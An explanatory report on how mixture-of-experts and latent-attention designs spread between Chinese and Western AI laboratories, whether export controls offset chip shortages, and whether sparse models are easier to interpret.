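| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 2024 | 671 | 5.5 | 8 of 256 | MLA |
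| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 2025 | 400 | 4.3 | 1 of 128 | Grouped-query |
| Qwen3 235B | China | 2025 | 235 | 9.4 | 8 of 128 | Grouped-query |
| Kimi K2 | China | 2025 | 1,040 | 3.1 | 8 of 384 | MLA |
| GLM-4.5 | China | 2025 | 355 | 9.0 | 8 of 160 | Grouped-query |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | 2025 | 117 | 4.4 | 4 of 128 | Grouped-query, half the layers limited to recent tokens |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 2025 | 673 | 5.8 | 4 of 128 | MLA |
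| GLM-5 | China | 2026 | 744 | 5.4 | 8 of 256 | MLA with sparse attention |
| Qwen3.5 397B | China | 2026 | 397 | 4.3 | 10 of 512 | Mostly linear, some grouped-query |
| Nemotron 3 Super | US | 2026 | 120 | 10 | 22 of 512 | Mostly Mamba-2, some grouped-query |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | China | 2026 | 1,600 | 3.1 | 6 of 384 | Compressed and sparse |
| Motif 3 | South Korea | 2026 | 314 | 4.2 | 8 of 384 | MLA with differential attention |

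All ten models that DeepSeek did not build have at least 128 routed experts, but only four use a form of DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA). Mixture-of-experts (MoE) has therefore spread much further than MLA. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes fine-grained experts as part of the most common design for large MoE models by 2026. Shared experts are optional in that design, and laboratories still differ in how they balance the load across experts.

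A model can have many experts without copying DeepSeek's design. Llama 4 Maverick sends each token to a shared expert and only one routed expert, each four times as wide as V3's, and uses experts only in every other layer. Its design is closer to Google's Switch Transformer of 2021. Meta had little time to imitate V3, which came out about three months before Llama 4, although DeepSeek's first paper on small experts had been public since January 2024.

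Two of the newest American models are also sparse. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026), Amazon's Ergo, from December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion (5 per cent) are active. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a model with 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion (about 4 per cent) are active. The company trained a smaller model with a similar active share (12 of 276 billion) on Nvidia's GB300 systems, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026). US rules keep those systems out of China. An American laboratory with the newest chips evidently still finds it worthwhile to use a small part of its model for each token. However, the active share doesn't show whose version of MoE a laboratory followed, since a model can reach 4 per cent with a few large experts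 or many small ones.

### Other ways to save memory

Several laboratories reduced the KV cache in a different way. In a linear-attention layer, the model updates a fixed-size summary with each token instead of storing a growing list of keys and values. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use a linear-attention method called Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers, so the cache grows a quarter as fast as it would if every layer stored keys and values. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models rely mostly on Mamba-2, which also keeps a fixed-size summary.

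Moonshot's experimental Kimi Linear combines this approach with MLA, using a linear method called Kimi Delta Attention. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) notes that, for a given amount of computation, Moonshot got its best results with three linear layers for every MLA layer, and nearly as good results with equal numbers of each.

MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, used linear attention in most layers of its M1 model in June 2025 but returned to ordinary attention with grouped queries for M2 that October. It explained that the cheaper methods looked as good on common tests but did worse on multi-step reasoning in large models. StepFun objected to MLA because it requires heavy computation, which is a problem on weaker chips. Chinese laboratories under the same export controls thus disagree about attention roughly as much as Western ones do, so a shortage of chips does not lead to one particular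 design.

OpenAI's gpt-oss contains little that was new. In *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, Raschka finds nothing unusual in it at first glance and says that leading developers tend to use the same base architecture with small changes. He suggests, as pure speculation, that this is partly because employees often move between laboratories. If so, companies could build similar models without copying each other's papers.

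### How the designs travelled

DeepSeek published almost everything another laboratory would need to copy its designs. Its papers give the equations, and for V4 it also released code that specifies details the paper leaves out. The trained weights come with a configuration file that lists the number of layers, heads and experts. Kimi K2's configuration file names DeepSeek-V3's model class, so software written for V3 can load K2.

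DeepSeek also released low-level code that makes the designs run fast. Nvidia's engineers used DeepSeek's communication library when they trained V3's architecture on H100s. With V4, DeepSeek published MegaMoE, the version for Nvidia chips of its software for overlapping calculation with data transfers. Without such code, a new design that needs less computation may still run slowly.

Serving software gives laboratories another reason to copy V3's structure. Two free programs, vLLM and SGLang, are the most popular tools for running open-weight models, according to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Both supported V3 early on, and vLLM runs Mistral Large 3 with a thin layer of code on top of its V3 version. A laboratory that keeps V3's structure benefits from years of other people's tuning, while one that invents a new kind of attention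 has to write and maintain the code itself. Some of MLA's spread may reflect this convenience as well as the method's quality.

### Converting existing models to MLA

Developers can also add MLA to a model trained without it. Ji, Guo and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 2 7B and three smaller models in *Towards Economical Inference* (2025).

Llama rotates every pair of numbers in a key to mark the token's position, while MLA can compress only unrotated numbers. The researchers therefore measured how much each pair contributed to the attention scores in each head. They kept the rotation for the pairs that contributed most and removed it from the rest.

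Next they compressed the matrices that produce the unrotated parts of the keys and the values. They placed the two side by side as one matrix W and used singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a product

W = U × S × Vᵀ,

in which S contains only a list of strengths, one for each independent pattern in W. Dropping the weakest patterns leaves a good approximation with far fewer numbers. Multiplying U by the square root of S gives MLA's down-projection, and multiplying the square root of S by Vᵀ gives its up-projection. The new model thus starts with most of what the old one had learned.

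Finally, they trained the converted model a little more to repair the damage. For Llama 2 this took 6 billion tokens, 0.3 per cent of the 2 trillion that Meta had used. The table gives average scores on six tests of knowledge and common sense after different reductions in cache size.

| Model | Unconverted | Cache 69% smaller | Cache 81% smaller | Cache 88% smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 135M | 44.3 | 43.1 | 41.8 | 41.0 |
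| SmolLM 360M | 49.6 | 47.9 | 46.9 | 45.0 |
| SmolLM 1.7B | 55.9 | 54.8 | 54.7 | 53.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 60.2 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 59.0 |

The strongest compression cut the stored numbers per head from 256 to 32. Llama 2 lost only 1.3 points with it, while the two smallest models lost more than three. Ji and colleagues also report a 92.19 per cent smaller cache for Llama 2, with a drop of 0.5 per cent on LongBench, a test with long texts. The cache reduction matches the mildest compression combined with 4-bit instead of 16-bit storage, which would leave 0.3125 × 0.25 = 0.078 of the original cache.

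The six tests use short questions, which barely test the cache, so the LongBench result is better evidence that the converted model can still use earlier text. The experiment shows that a developer can move a popular American model to a Chinese design at low cost, but not that companies do so. Meta had already replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3 by then.

### Running and studying the models

Chinese models have become the usual starting point for developers who need strong open weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists eleven key releases between Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and August 2026. Ten are Chinese, and the other is gpt-oss. Huxiu reports that the American coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Cursor's users were therefore using a model with MLA and fine-grained experts.

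Download counts can overstate how far a design has spread, though. According to Huxiu, users of Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, have downloaded the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 85 million times. DeepSeek made that version by training one of Alibaba's small Qwen models on R1's outputs. It is a dense model with grouped-query attention, so those downloads spread DeepSeek's name and some of R1's skills but none of its architecture.

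Jin and colleagues measured how often researchers mention Chinese models by searching the titles and abstracts of AI preprints for five model families: Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. They assigned each paper to the country with the most authors on it. American and Chinese researchers mentioned the Chinese families, Qwen and DeepSeek, at broadly similar rates. The result was similar for papers from 46 company groups, 35 American and 11 Chinese, with a modest preference for models from the company's own country.

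The same study compared how many modified versions developers had made of similar American and Chinese models. It found 207 based on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and 55 based on Llama's equivalent. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Llama had 287 and Qwen had 33. These counts come from one public leaderboard and cover uploads only up to March 2025. All four original models are dense, so the counts also don't show whether MoE or MLA spread.

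Jin and colleagues searched the full text of US patent applications and granted patents and found frequent references to Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly any to Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. They suspect that lawyers and compliance concerns discourage companies from naming Chinese models, and that patents therefore understate how much American firms use them.

Publication delays may explain part of the gap. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, so one filed when DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025 would have become public around July 2026. Llama came out almost two years before R1. The delay explains less for Qwen, because Alibaba released the first Qwen models in 2023. Searching for model names would also miss a patent that relies on MLA without mentioning DeepSeek.

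Some researchers outside China study the designs themselves. *Complex KDA* (2026) examines what Kimi Delta Attention can and cannot compute. Swiss and European Union programmes partly funded the work, and the researchers ran their experiments on public supercomputers in Italy, Germany, Portugal and Spain.

### What Chinese laboratories took from the West

Chinese labs also drew on designs from outside China. Moonshot's delta attention builds on Gated DeltaNet, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Nvidia published in 2024. Before Moonshot released Kimi K3, Nvidia had also described a design for Nemotron 3 in which experts work on shortened vectors.

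V4 uses a good deal of Western research. Its attention layers use a form of Google's multi-query attention. The fixed rule that assigns experts in its first layers comes from a 2021 paper by Facebook researchers.

V4 also uses attention sinks, as OpenAI's gpt-oss does. *DeepSeek-V4* cites OpenAI and an earlier academic paper for the method. Normally a head's attention weights must add up to one, even if nothing in the text is relevant to it. An attention sink adds a trained number to the denominator when the model computes the weights, so they add up to less than one. For example, two entries with exponentiated scores of 3 and 1 would normally have weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A sink of 4 reduces these to 0.375 and 0.125, which halves the head's contribution.

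Muon, the procedure that adjusts most of V4's parameters during training, crossed borders more than once. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, and his collaborators introduced it in 2024. Moonshot adapted it for large models in 2025, and DeepSeek then adopted it with further changes. The correction that training computes for a matrix is usually strong in a few directions and weak in the others. Muon makes it about equally strong in all of them by repeatedly applying

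s → 3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵

to each strength s. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one step and 0.99 after two. DeepSeek applies eight such steps, then two with other coefficients that settle the values at 1.

Western laboratories were adopting useful Chinese ideas before the export controls. Chinese researchers published rotary position embedding in 2021, and Google used it in its PaLM model in April 2022, six months before the first chip rule. The later spread of DeepSeek's designs is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the controls had an effect.

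### The leading closed models

The evidence on adoption comes almost entirely from open-weight models, because the companies with the strongest models publish little about how they build them. OpenAI left GPT-4's size and architecture out of its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. Anthropic's reports on its Claude models deal mainly with abilities, behavior and safety.

Google has disclosed somewhat more. Its reports on Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 describe both as sparse MoE models, but don't give the number of experts or the type of attention. The Gemini 1.5 report appeared in February 2024, a month after DeepSeek's paper on fine-grained experts, and cites Google's own MoE research going back to 2017, so DeepSeek is very unlikely to have been the reason Google chose MoE.

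Open models from these companies are only a partial guide, because a company may build its paid models differently. The gpt-oss models show that OpenAI was using many small experts by August 2025, but not whether its main models used them earlier. Outsiders cannot tell whether a closed laboratory copied MLA from DeepSeek, invented something similar years ago or never used it.

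## Did efficient designs make up for the missing chips?

If a Chinese laboratory needs only an eighth as much compute as an American one to train the same model, having an eighth as much does not put it at a disadvantage. Efficient designs could therefore cancel out the effect of the export controls, whether or not the controls led to those designs. Judging whether they have requires estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones and how much less compute Chinese developers have.

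### How far behind are the models?

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so this comparison gives a reasonable estimate of the gap between the two countries' models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and the release of a model with public weights that matches it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. An estimate made just after a release therefore looks more favorable to China than a later one. On their release days, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek-R1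 was 130. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind even though Amazon can buy any chip it wants, so access to chips does not guarantee a strong model.

The gap between Chinese and American models depends on the test. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, compared with its earlier estimate of three months. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Moonshot model scored 55 on another index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of three other leading American models at 53.

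*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Together, these estimates put the lag between three and ten months. They cover only released models, and laboratories in both countries may have better unreleased ones.

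### How much less compute does China have?

Azeem Azhar, founder of the newsletter Exponential View, and his colleague Hannah Petrovic wrote the account of 14 Chinese AI organizations that Huxiu published in translation in May 2026. They estimate that American developers had three times as much compute as Chinese ones in 2023 and almost eight times as much by early 2026. At the end of 2025, Chinese laboratories had roughly as much compute as American ones did two years earlier.

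Other estimates are similar or higher. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the American advantage at about tenfold. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. According to one estimate in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

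National totals probably understate the disadvantage of a single Chinese laboratory. Azhar and Petrovic note that five companies account for most American training compute, while China's is divided among many more.

The controls are only one reason for the gap, because Chinese companies also have less money to spend. According to Azhar and Petrovic, Chinese AI start-ups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, while American ones raised $285 billion. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that export controls and limited capital together restrict Chinese laboratories' access to compute. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, Chinese companies would have bought fewer than their American rivals.

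### Testing the four-to-seven-times estimate

Azhar and Petrovic argue that Chinese models should be at least two years behind American ones if both countries used the same methods. They put the actual lag at six to eight months. From this they conclude that Chinese laboratories get 4 to 7 times as much out of each unit of compute as predicted by scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it.

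Their other figures lead to nearly the same range. If China at the end of 2025 had an eighth of America's compute, and that was as much as America had two years earlier, then American compute grew eightfold in two years, or by a factor of √8 = 2.8 a year. A Chinese model that is m months behind matches an American model from a time when American laboratories had less compute by a factor of 2.8^(m/12). The part of the eightfold gap that compute leaves unexplained is

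8 / 2.8^(m/12),

which is 4.8 for a lag of six months and 4.0 for eight. The two also suggest that half of Chinese compute serves customers, which would leave Chinese laboratories with about as much for training as American ones had in mid-2023. The gap in training compute would then be about 13, and the unexplained factor 6.7 to 8.

The trouble with this estimate is that it treats training efficiency as roughly constant. In fact, methods improve everywhere, by a factor of about 3 a year on the Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier. A Chinese laboratory that merely keeps up with current methods gets about twice as much from its compute as an American laboratory did eight months earlier. Taking this into account, the unexplained factor is

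8 / (2.8 × 3)^(m/12).

The table compares the two calculations for different lags.

| Lag of Chinese models | Unexplained factor, constant methods | Unexplained factor, methods improving threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 6 months | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| 8 months | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 10 months | 3.4 | 1.3 |

If Chinese laboratories were as efficient as American ones, an eightfold gap in compute would put them about 12 months behind. They are closer than that, so they do get more from their compute, but only about 2 to 3 times as much if the lag is six to eight months. Using the larger, 13-fold gap in training compute would make every number in the table about two thirds higher. The calculation is rough because it applies national totals to individual models, but it shows how much the result depends on which measure of the lag is used.

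Better design may not explain all of the remaining factor. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer benefit from some of the work that the stronger model's developer paid for. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this on a large scale since 2024. The agencies claimed that distillation had allowed DeepSeek to understate its training cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

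Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation can save. The open model Olmo 3, which was developed using distillation among other techniques, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Four billion tokens of R1's output were enough to give smaller models much of its ability, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but does not close it. It warns that the evidence is patchy, that distilled models may do better on tests than in general use, and that reasoning models also need large-scale training by trial and error. A severalfold saving would still be enough to explain the whole remaining factor in most rows of the table.

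Moonshot disputes this explanation. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports the company's statement that Kimi K3's gains came from its own architecture, including its linear attention and its large set of compressed experts. He adds that Moonshot improved the model again with K3.1 Pro after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is good evidence that Moonshot can make progress without much new output from American models. It is weaker evidence about how the company first got close to them, and Moonshot could have kept outputs it had collected earlier. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also casts doubt on distillation as the explanation for most Chinese advances, because Chinese researchers publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers. That share is evidence of the quality of Chinese research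 in general, not of how any particular model was made.

The multiplier would also be lower if the estimates miss some of the compute that Chinese laboratories used. Azhar and Petrovic appear to count data centres in Malaysia and Singapore, so renting there doesn't by itself explain their result. But they describe Nvidia's Blackwell chips as out of reach for Chinese laboratories, while the Asia Society's report from Shanghai concluded that the leading Chinese models were trained largely on rented chips of that class. If the report is right, the best models were trained with more compute than a national average suggests.

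Smuggled chips may also have given China more compute than the estimate assumes. The commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion, about four times what Nvidia sold to China under licence in the quarter to October 2026. If China had 50 per cent more compute than assumed, the eightfold gap would shrink to 5.3-fold and every unexplained factor would fall by a third.

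### Why better methods don't close the gap

Suppose an American laboratory has 800 units of compute a year and a Chinese one has 100. The Chinese laboratory invents a way to halve the compute needed for training, so its 100 units are now equivalent to 200. While the method is secret, the American laboratory's advantage shrinks from eightfold to fourfold. Once the method is published, the American laboratory can use it too, so its 800 units become equivalent to 1,600 and its advantage is eightfold again. To close the gap entirely, the Chinese laboratory would need three such methods that its rival did not have, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

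DeepSeek and Moonshot publish most of their methods, while the leading American laboratories keep many of theirs secret. This openness helps Chinese laboratories learn from one another, but it also lets American laboratories use the same methods, so it tends to preserve the gap between the countries. Epoch AI also notes that laboratories in each country copy those in the other, and that some inventions, such as the transformer, save more compute in larger training runs.

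Scarce compute also makes new methods harder to find. Suppose both laboratories spend half their compute on experiments, and a test large enough to give a reliable result uses 5 units. The Chinese laboratory can run 10 tests a year and the American one 80. If one idea in 20 works, the Chinese laboratory finds a useful method every two years on average, and the American laboratory finds four a year. To match that, the Chinese researchers would have to pick ideas that work eight times as often.

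The chip shortage may lead Chinese laboratories to make somewhat better research choices. Epoch AI says a shortage pushes laboratories to be efficient and to take more risks, since they lose less from a failed training run than a company that trains much larger models. But it also notes that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed scaling laws, reasoning models and the modern transformer-based language model. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so they evidently still need a lot of compute for research even though they copy published methods.

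Efficient designs can narrow the gap in research compute when they reduce the compute needed to serve users. Suppose the Chinese laboratory uses 50 of its 100 units to serve users and the American laboratory uses 200 of its 800, which leaves 50 and 600 for research and training. If both adopt a design that halves the compute needed to generate text, they will have 75 and 700 units left. The American laboratory then has 9.3 times as much compute for research and training, down from 12 times. DeepSeek's methods for shrinking the KV cache save compute in this way.

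This advantage depends on demand staying the same, but people usually use more text when it gets cheaper. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese services were already processing about 9,000 trillion tokens a month by February 2026, more than twice as many as the main American and European suppliers. Their translators note that the Chinese total would be only about half that based on official Chinese figures.

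### Delays in late 2026

Chinese progress seemed to slow in the autumn of 2026. 佘 writes that from late July until Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, Chinese developers released only small, fast models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released new flagships. The lull came after American companies tightened their defences against distillation and before the November 2026 rule on chips in foreign data centres. It lasted only about three months, too short to establish a trend.

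The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives more specific evidence, from unnamed people familiar with the companies. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of these people attributed the delay partly to safeguards against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas compute.

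These reports are evidence that distillation partly explains the small lag, since a company that did not depend on American outputs would not have lost time when they became harder to get. They are weaker evidence about the chip rule, which had been in force for only a week, so Moonshot's longer interval is still a forecast. Data centres in Asia have begun to look for American customers to replace Chinese ones, which is an early sign that the rule is having an effect. The hourly rental price of a B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, also fell by 7 per cent in less than a month, though this could have other causes.

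Z.ai's response looks like the effect that critics of the controls describe. On 23 November, it released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If the claim is right, the company found a way to improve with less compute while its larger model was delayed. It still planned to train the larger model, though, so the new design was not a full substitute for compute.

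*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says the lag could reach nine months. The growth rates used above give a similar figure. At a combined rate of 2.8 × 3 = 8.4 times a year, each doubling of the gap in compute adds about four months to the lag, so one doubling would leave a country that is now four months behind about eight months behind.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in 2026 that Huawei's systems need four processors for each of Nvidia's, according to a transcript of a discussion about the company's plans (Sinocism, 2026). If that is right, DeepSeek would have to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The Chinese outlet Guiji Guancha Pro published the transcript on 23 July, and Sinocism translated it. The outlet compiled and lightly edited it from more than three hours of discussion, so it has less authority than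 a statement issued by DeepSeek.

DeepSeek also needed more money. According to Sinocism's translation, it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside financing, with 20 billion yuan from Liang. That is more than half of what all Chinese AI start-ups raised in 2025. In 2024, Liang had said that DeepSeek's problem was chips, not money.

### Did the controls backfire?

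Azhar and Petrovic compare Chinese laboratories to Toyota, which developed a cheaper way to make cars when steel and capital were scarce and later outcompeted Detroit's carmakers. They say the controls created America's toughest competitor. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories found efficient attention methods because they had less compute, while American laboratories at first used more compute on inefficient ones.

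Prices are the best evidence for this view. Azhar and Petrovic report that Claude Opus 4.6 cost 11 times as much as DeepSeek's V4-Pro for reading text and 28 times as much for writing it, though the two models have broadly similar abilities in some areas. Zhipu reported a gross margin of 50 per cent on GLM-5, so Chinese companies are not simply selling below cost. The cofounder of Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks it tracks reasonably well, at a fifth of the cost. A country that wants to win customers abroad may care more about low prices than about a lead of a few months on the hardest problems. But prices also reflect what sellers think they can charge, so they exaggerate the difference in efficiency.

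Supporters of strict controls say that the policy was sound but too loose or too slow. A former Biden administration official said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that the government had bet that scaling laws would keep holding, which would make large concentrations of chips increasingly important. Lennart Heim, who studies AI and compute, told ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that nobody should expect controls to have an immediate effect on systems trained with about 20,000 chips. He expected them to matter more once training needed far more chips or many people wanted to use the models. RAND likewise argues that the country with more compute can run more AI workers across its economy, even if both countries have equally good models.

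For most of their history, the controls also left large gaps. Chinese companies could buy nearly equivalent chips for the first year and rent the best ones abroad until November 2026. Supporters can therefore argue that strict controls have hardly been tried. The gaps weaken the opposing argument too, that the controls pushed Chinese companies to become efficient, because looser controls can explain less of that efficiency.

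The two readings are more compatible than they seem. If the controls divided Chinese compute by a factor k and raised Chinese efficiency by a factor e, they increased Chinese capability only if e is greater than k. If the controls caused all of the growth in the compute gap, from three times in 2023 to eight times in 2026, then k is 8/3, or about 2.7. This estimate may be too high, since American spending also soared, or too low, since the controls were already in force in 2023.

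The value of e was probably smaller than 2.7. Mixture-of-experts would have spread in China without the controls, and the argument that the controls produced multi-head latent attention is weak. For lags of six months or more, the total efficiency advantage in the table is at most 2.7, and distillation and uncounted chips probably explain part of it. The controls therefore seem to have slowed Chinese laboratories more than they helped them. Even Azhar and Petrovic, who consider the policy a failure, heard at every laboratory that it lacked compute, which they say led to fewer experiments and smaller models. A scholar interviewed by the Harvard Kennedy School also says that American policy has slowed the leading Chinese laboratories, but warns that it may harm American interests in other ways.

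The controls could still backfire by speeding up China's efforts to make its own chips and end its dependence on American ones. Huang and others make this argument against stricter rules, according to Rhodium Group. The research firm compared a policy of letting Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud providers with one of enforcing strict limits on renting, smuggling and licensed sales. The table gives the projected ratio of American to Chinese compute under each policy.

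| Policy | 2027 | 2030, Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised renting | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement produces the larger gap in every column. But if strict enforcement itself caused Chinese production to grow quickly, it should be compared with supervised renting under slow growth, and the gap would be 5 in both cases. Strict enforcement would then give the United States a larger lead in the years before 2030, but not in 2030 itself.

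Whether a temporary lead is worth the tradeoff depends on how AI develops. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls think AI systems may soon be able to build better successors without human help, which would make a lead in the next few years decisive. Huang sees this as another step in the normal course of AI development. If he is right, Chinese chip production in 2030 matters more than a 12-to-1 gap in 2027.

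## Are the resulting models easier or harder to understand and oversee?

Researchers check what a model is doing by studying the numbers inside it and by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. A design that saves compute can make either check easier or harder, even if its developers never considered the effect on safety.

A model's internals are hard to study mainly because its neurons are hard to interpret. A neuron is one of the values in the inner layer of a feed-forward network, and it often responds to several unrelated concepts because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers usually address this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector from the model as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries, called features, are usually easier to describe than neurons. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models might have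 less need for sparse autoencoders, since each expert processes only some of the tokens and so has fewer concepts to represent.

### Are the neurons in sparse models clearer?

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that, in very small artificial models, MoE models kept concepts more separate than dense networks with a comparable prediction error, but left open whether this holds for large models.

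Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested 12 real models in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, including parts of speech and types of computer code, from a few neurons at a time. If one neuron is enough, the model has a neuron that is more or less dedicated to that concept. The classifiers did better with neurons from experts than with neurons from dense models with similar numbers of active parameters, and the gap was largest when they could use only one neuron. They also did better on sparser models, with higher scores on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts, than on Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8. DeepSeek-V3 was too large for the researchers' hardware, but they expect the same result for it.

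The comparison favours MoE in two ways. First, Herbst and his co-authors took the score of the best expert in the whole model. OLMoE, one of the models they tested, has 1,024 experts to choose from (16 layers of 64), while a dense model has one feed-forward network per layer. Second, they tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

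In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result for a different part of the model. They trained small models from scratch on 10 billion tokens, each using nearly the same computation per token. They had a language model describe what each number in a layer's output responds to, and tested the descriptions on new text. A higher readability score means a description fits its own number better than it fits others.

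| Model | Prediction error | Readability | Readability with a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.489 |
| Standard MoE | 2.22 | 0.268 | not reported |
| Redesigned MoE | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.556 |

The two results are compatible because Herbst and colleagues looked at neurons inside the experts, while Mankash and colleagues looked at the layer's output, where a standard MoE adds the experts' results together. In the redesigned model, each expert writes to one fixed position in the output, so experts cannot overwrite each other. This made the model easier to read than a dense one of about the same quality, but it lost most of the standard MoE's improvement in prediction. A laboratory short of compute would therefore have reason to choose the standard MoE, even though it is the least readable of the three.

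The redesign also made the model easier to control. Mankash and colleagues used 15 output positions to detect hazardous requests and 7 to push the model toward refusing. The model then began to refuse 99 of 100 hazardous requests and 9 of 100 harmless ones. When they applied the same method to the dense model, it refused only two hazardous requests.

None of these studies compares a large standard MoE model with a dense model of equal quality, so it is unclear whether MoE, as laboratories build it, makes large models easier to interpret.

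### Do experts have recognisable jobs?

DeepSeek split experts into smaller ones partly so that each could specialize. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, looked for such specialization in Qwen3-30B-A3B by training sparse autoencoders on the outputs of three MoE layers. A layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, so they could divide the strength of each feature exactly among the experts:

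strength of feature i = b(i) + Σ g(j) × w(i)·F(j), where the sum runs over the chosen experts j.

Here g(j) is the router's weight for expert j, F(j) is that expert's output, and w(i) and b(i) are a vector and a constant from the autoencoder. Suppose two experts have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their outputs match the feature with values of 3 and 0.5. They contribute 1.8 and 0.2, so the first expert provides 90 per cent of their combined contribution.

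For 57 to 62 per cent of the features in each layer, exactly one expert supplied, on average, at least a fifth of the feature's strength. Some experts had a clear subject. For one, 86.7 per cent of the sampled features concerned Java programming, compared with 1.9 per cent for the other experts. But another expert covered both algorithms and physical fitness. Of the 128 experts in that layer, 28 dealt mainly with computing and 21 with the form of text, such as punctuation, while art appeared in the description of only one.

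Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, got less encouraging results for OLMoE and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and grouped them by topic. The features fell into about 11 groups on average in both models, compared with one for an expert with a single subject and about 17 for random features. For example, one expert responded to C and C++ preprocessor commands and also to herbs and spices.

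The studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. Zhuo and colleagues asked what an expert contributes, while Lasy and colleagues asked what causes the router to choose it. The models also differ in how many experts each layer has. There are 32 in gpt-oss-20b and 64 in OLMoE, so each has to cover more subjects than one of Qwen's 128. DeepSeek-V3 has 256, but having more experts may not be enough to separate concepts. In a preliminary look at two Qwen models with 256 and 512 experts, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found signs that single experts still mix them.

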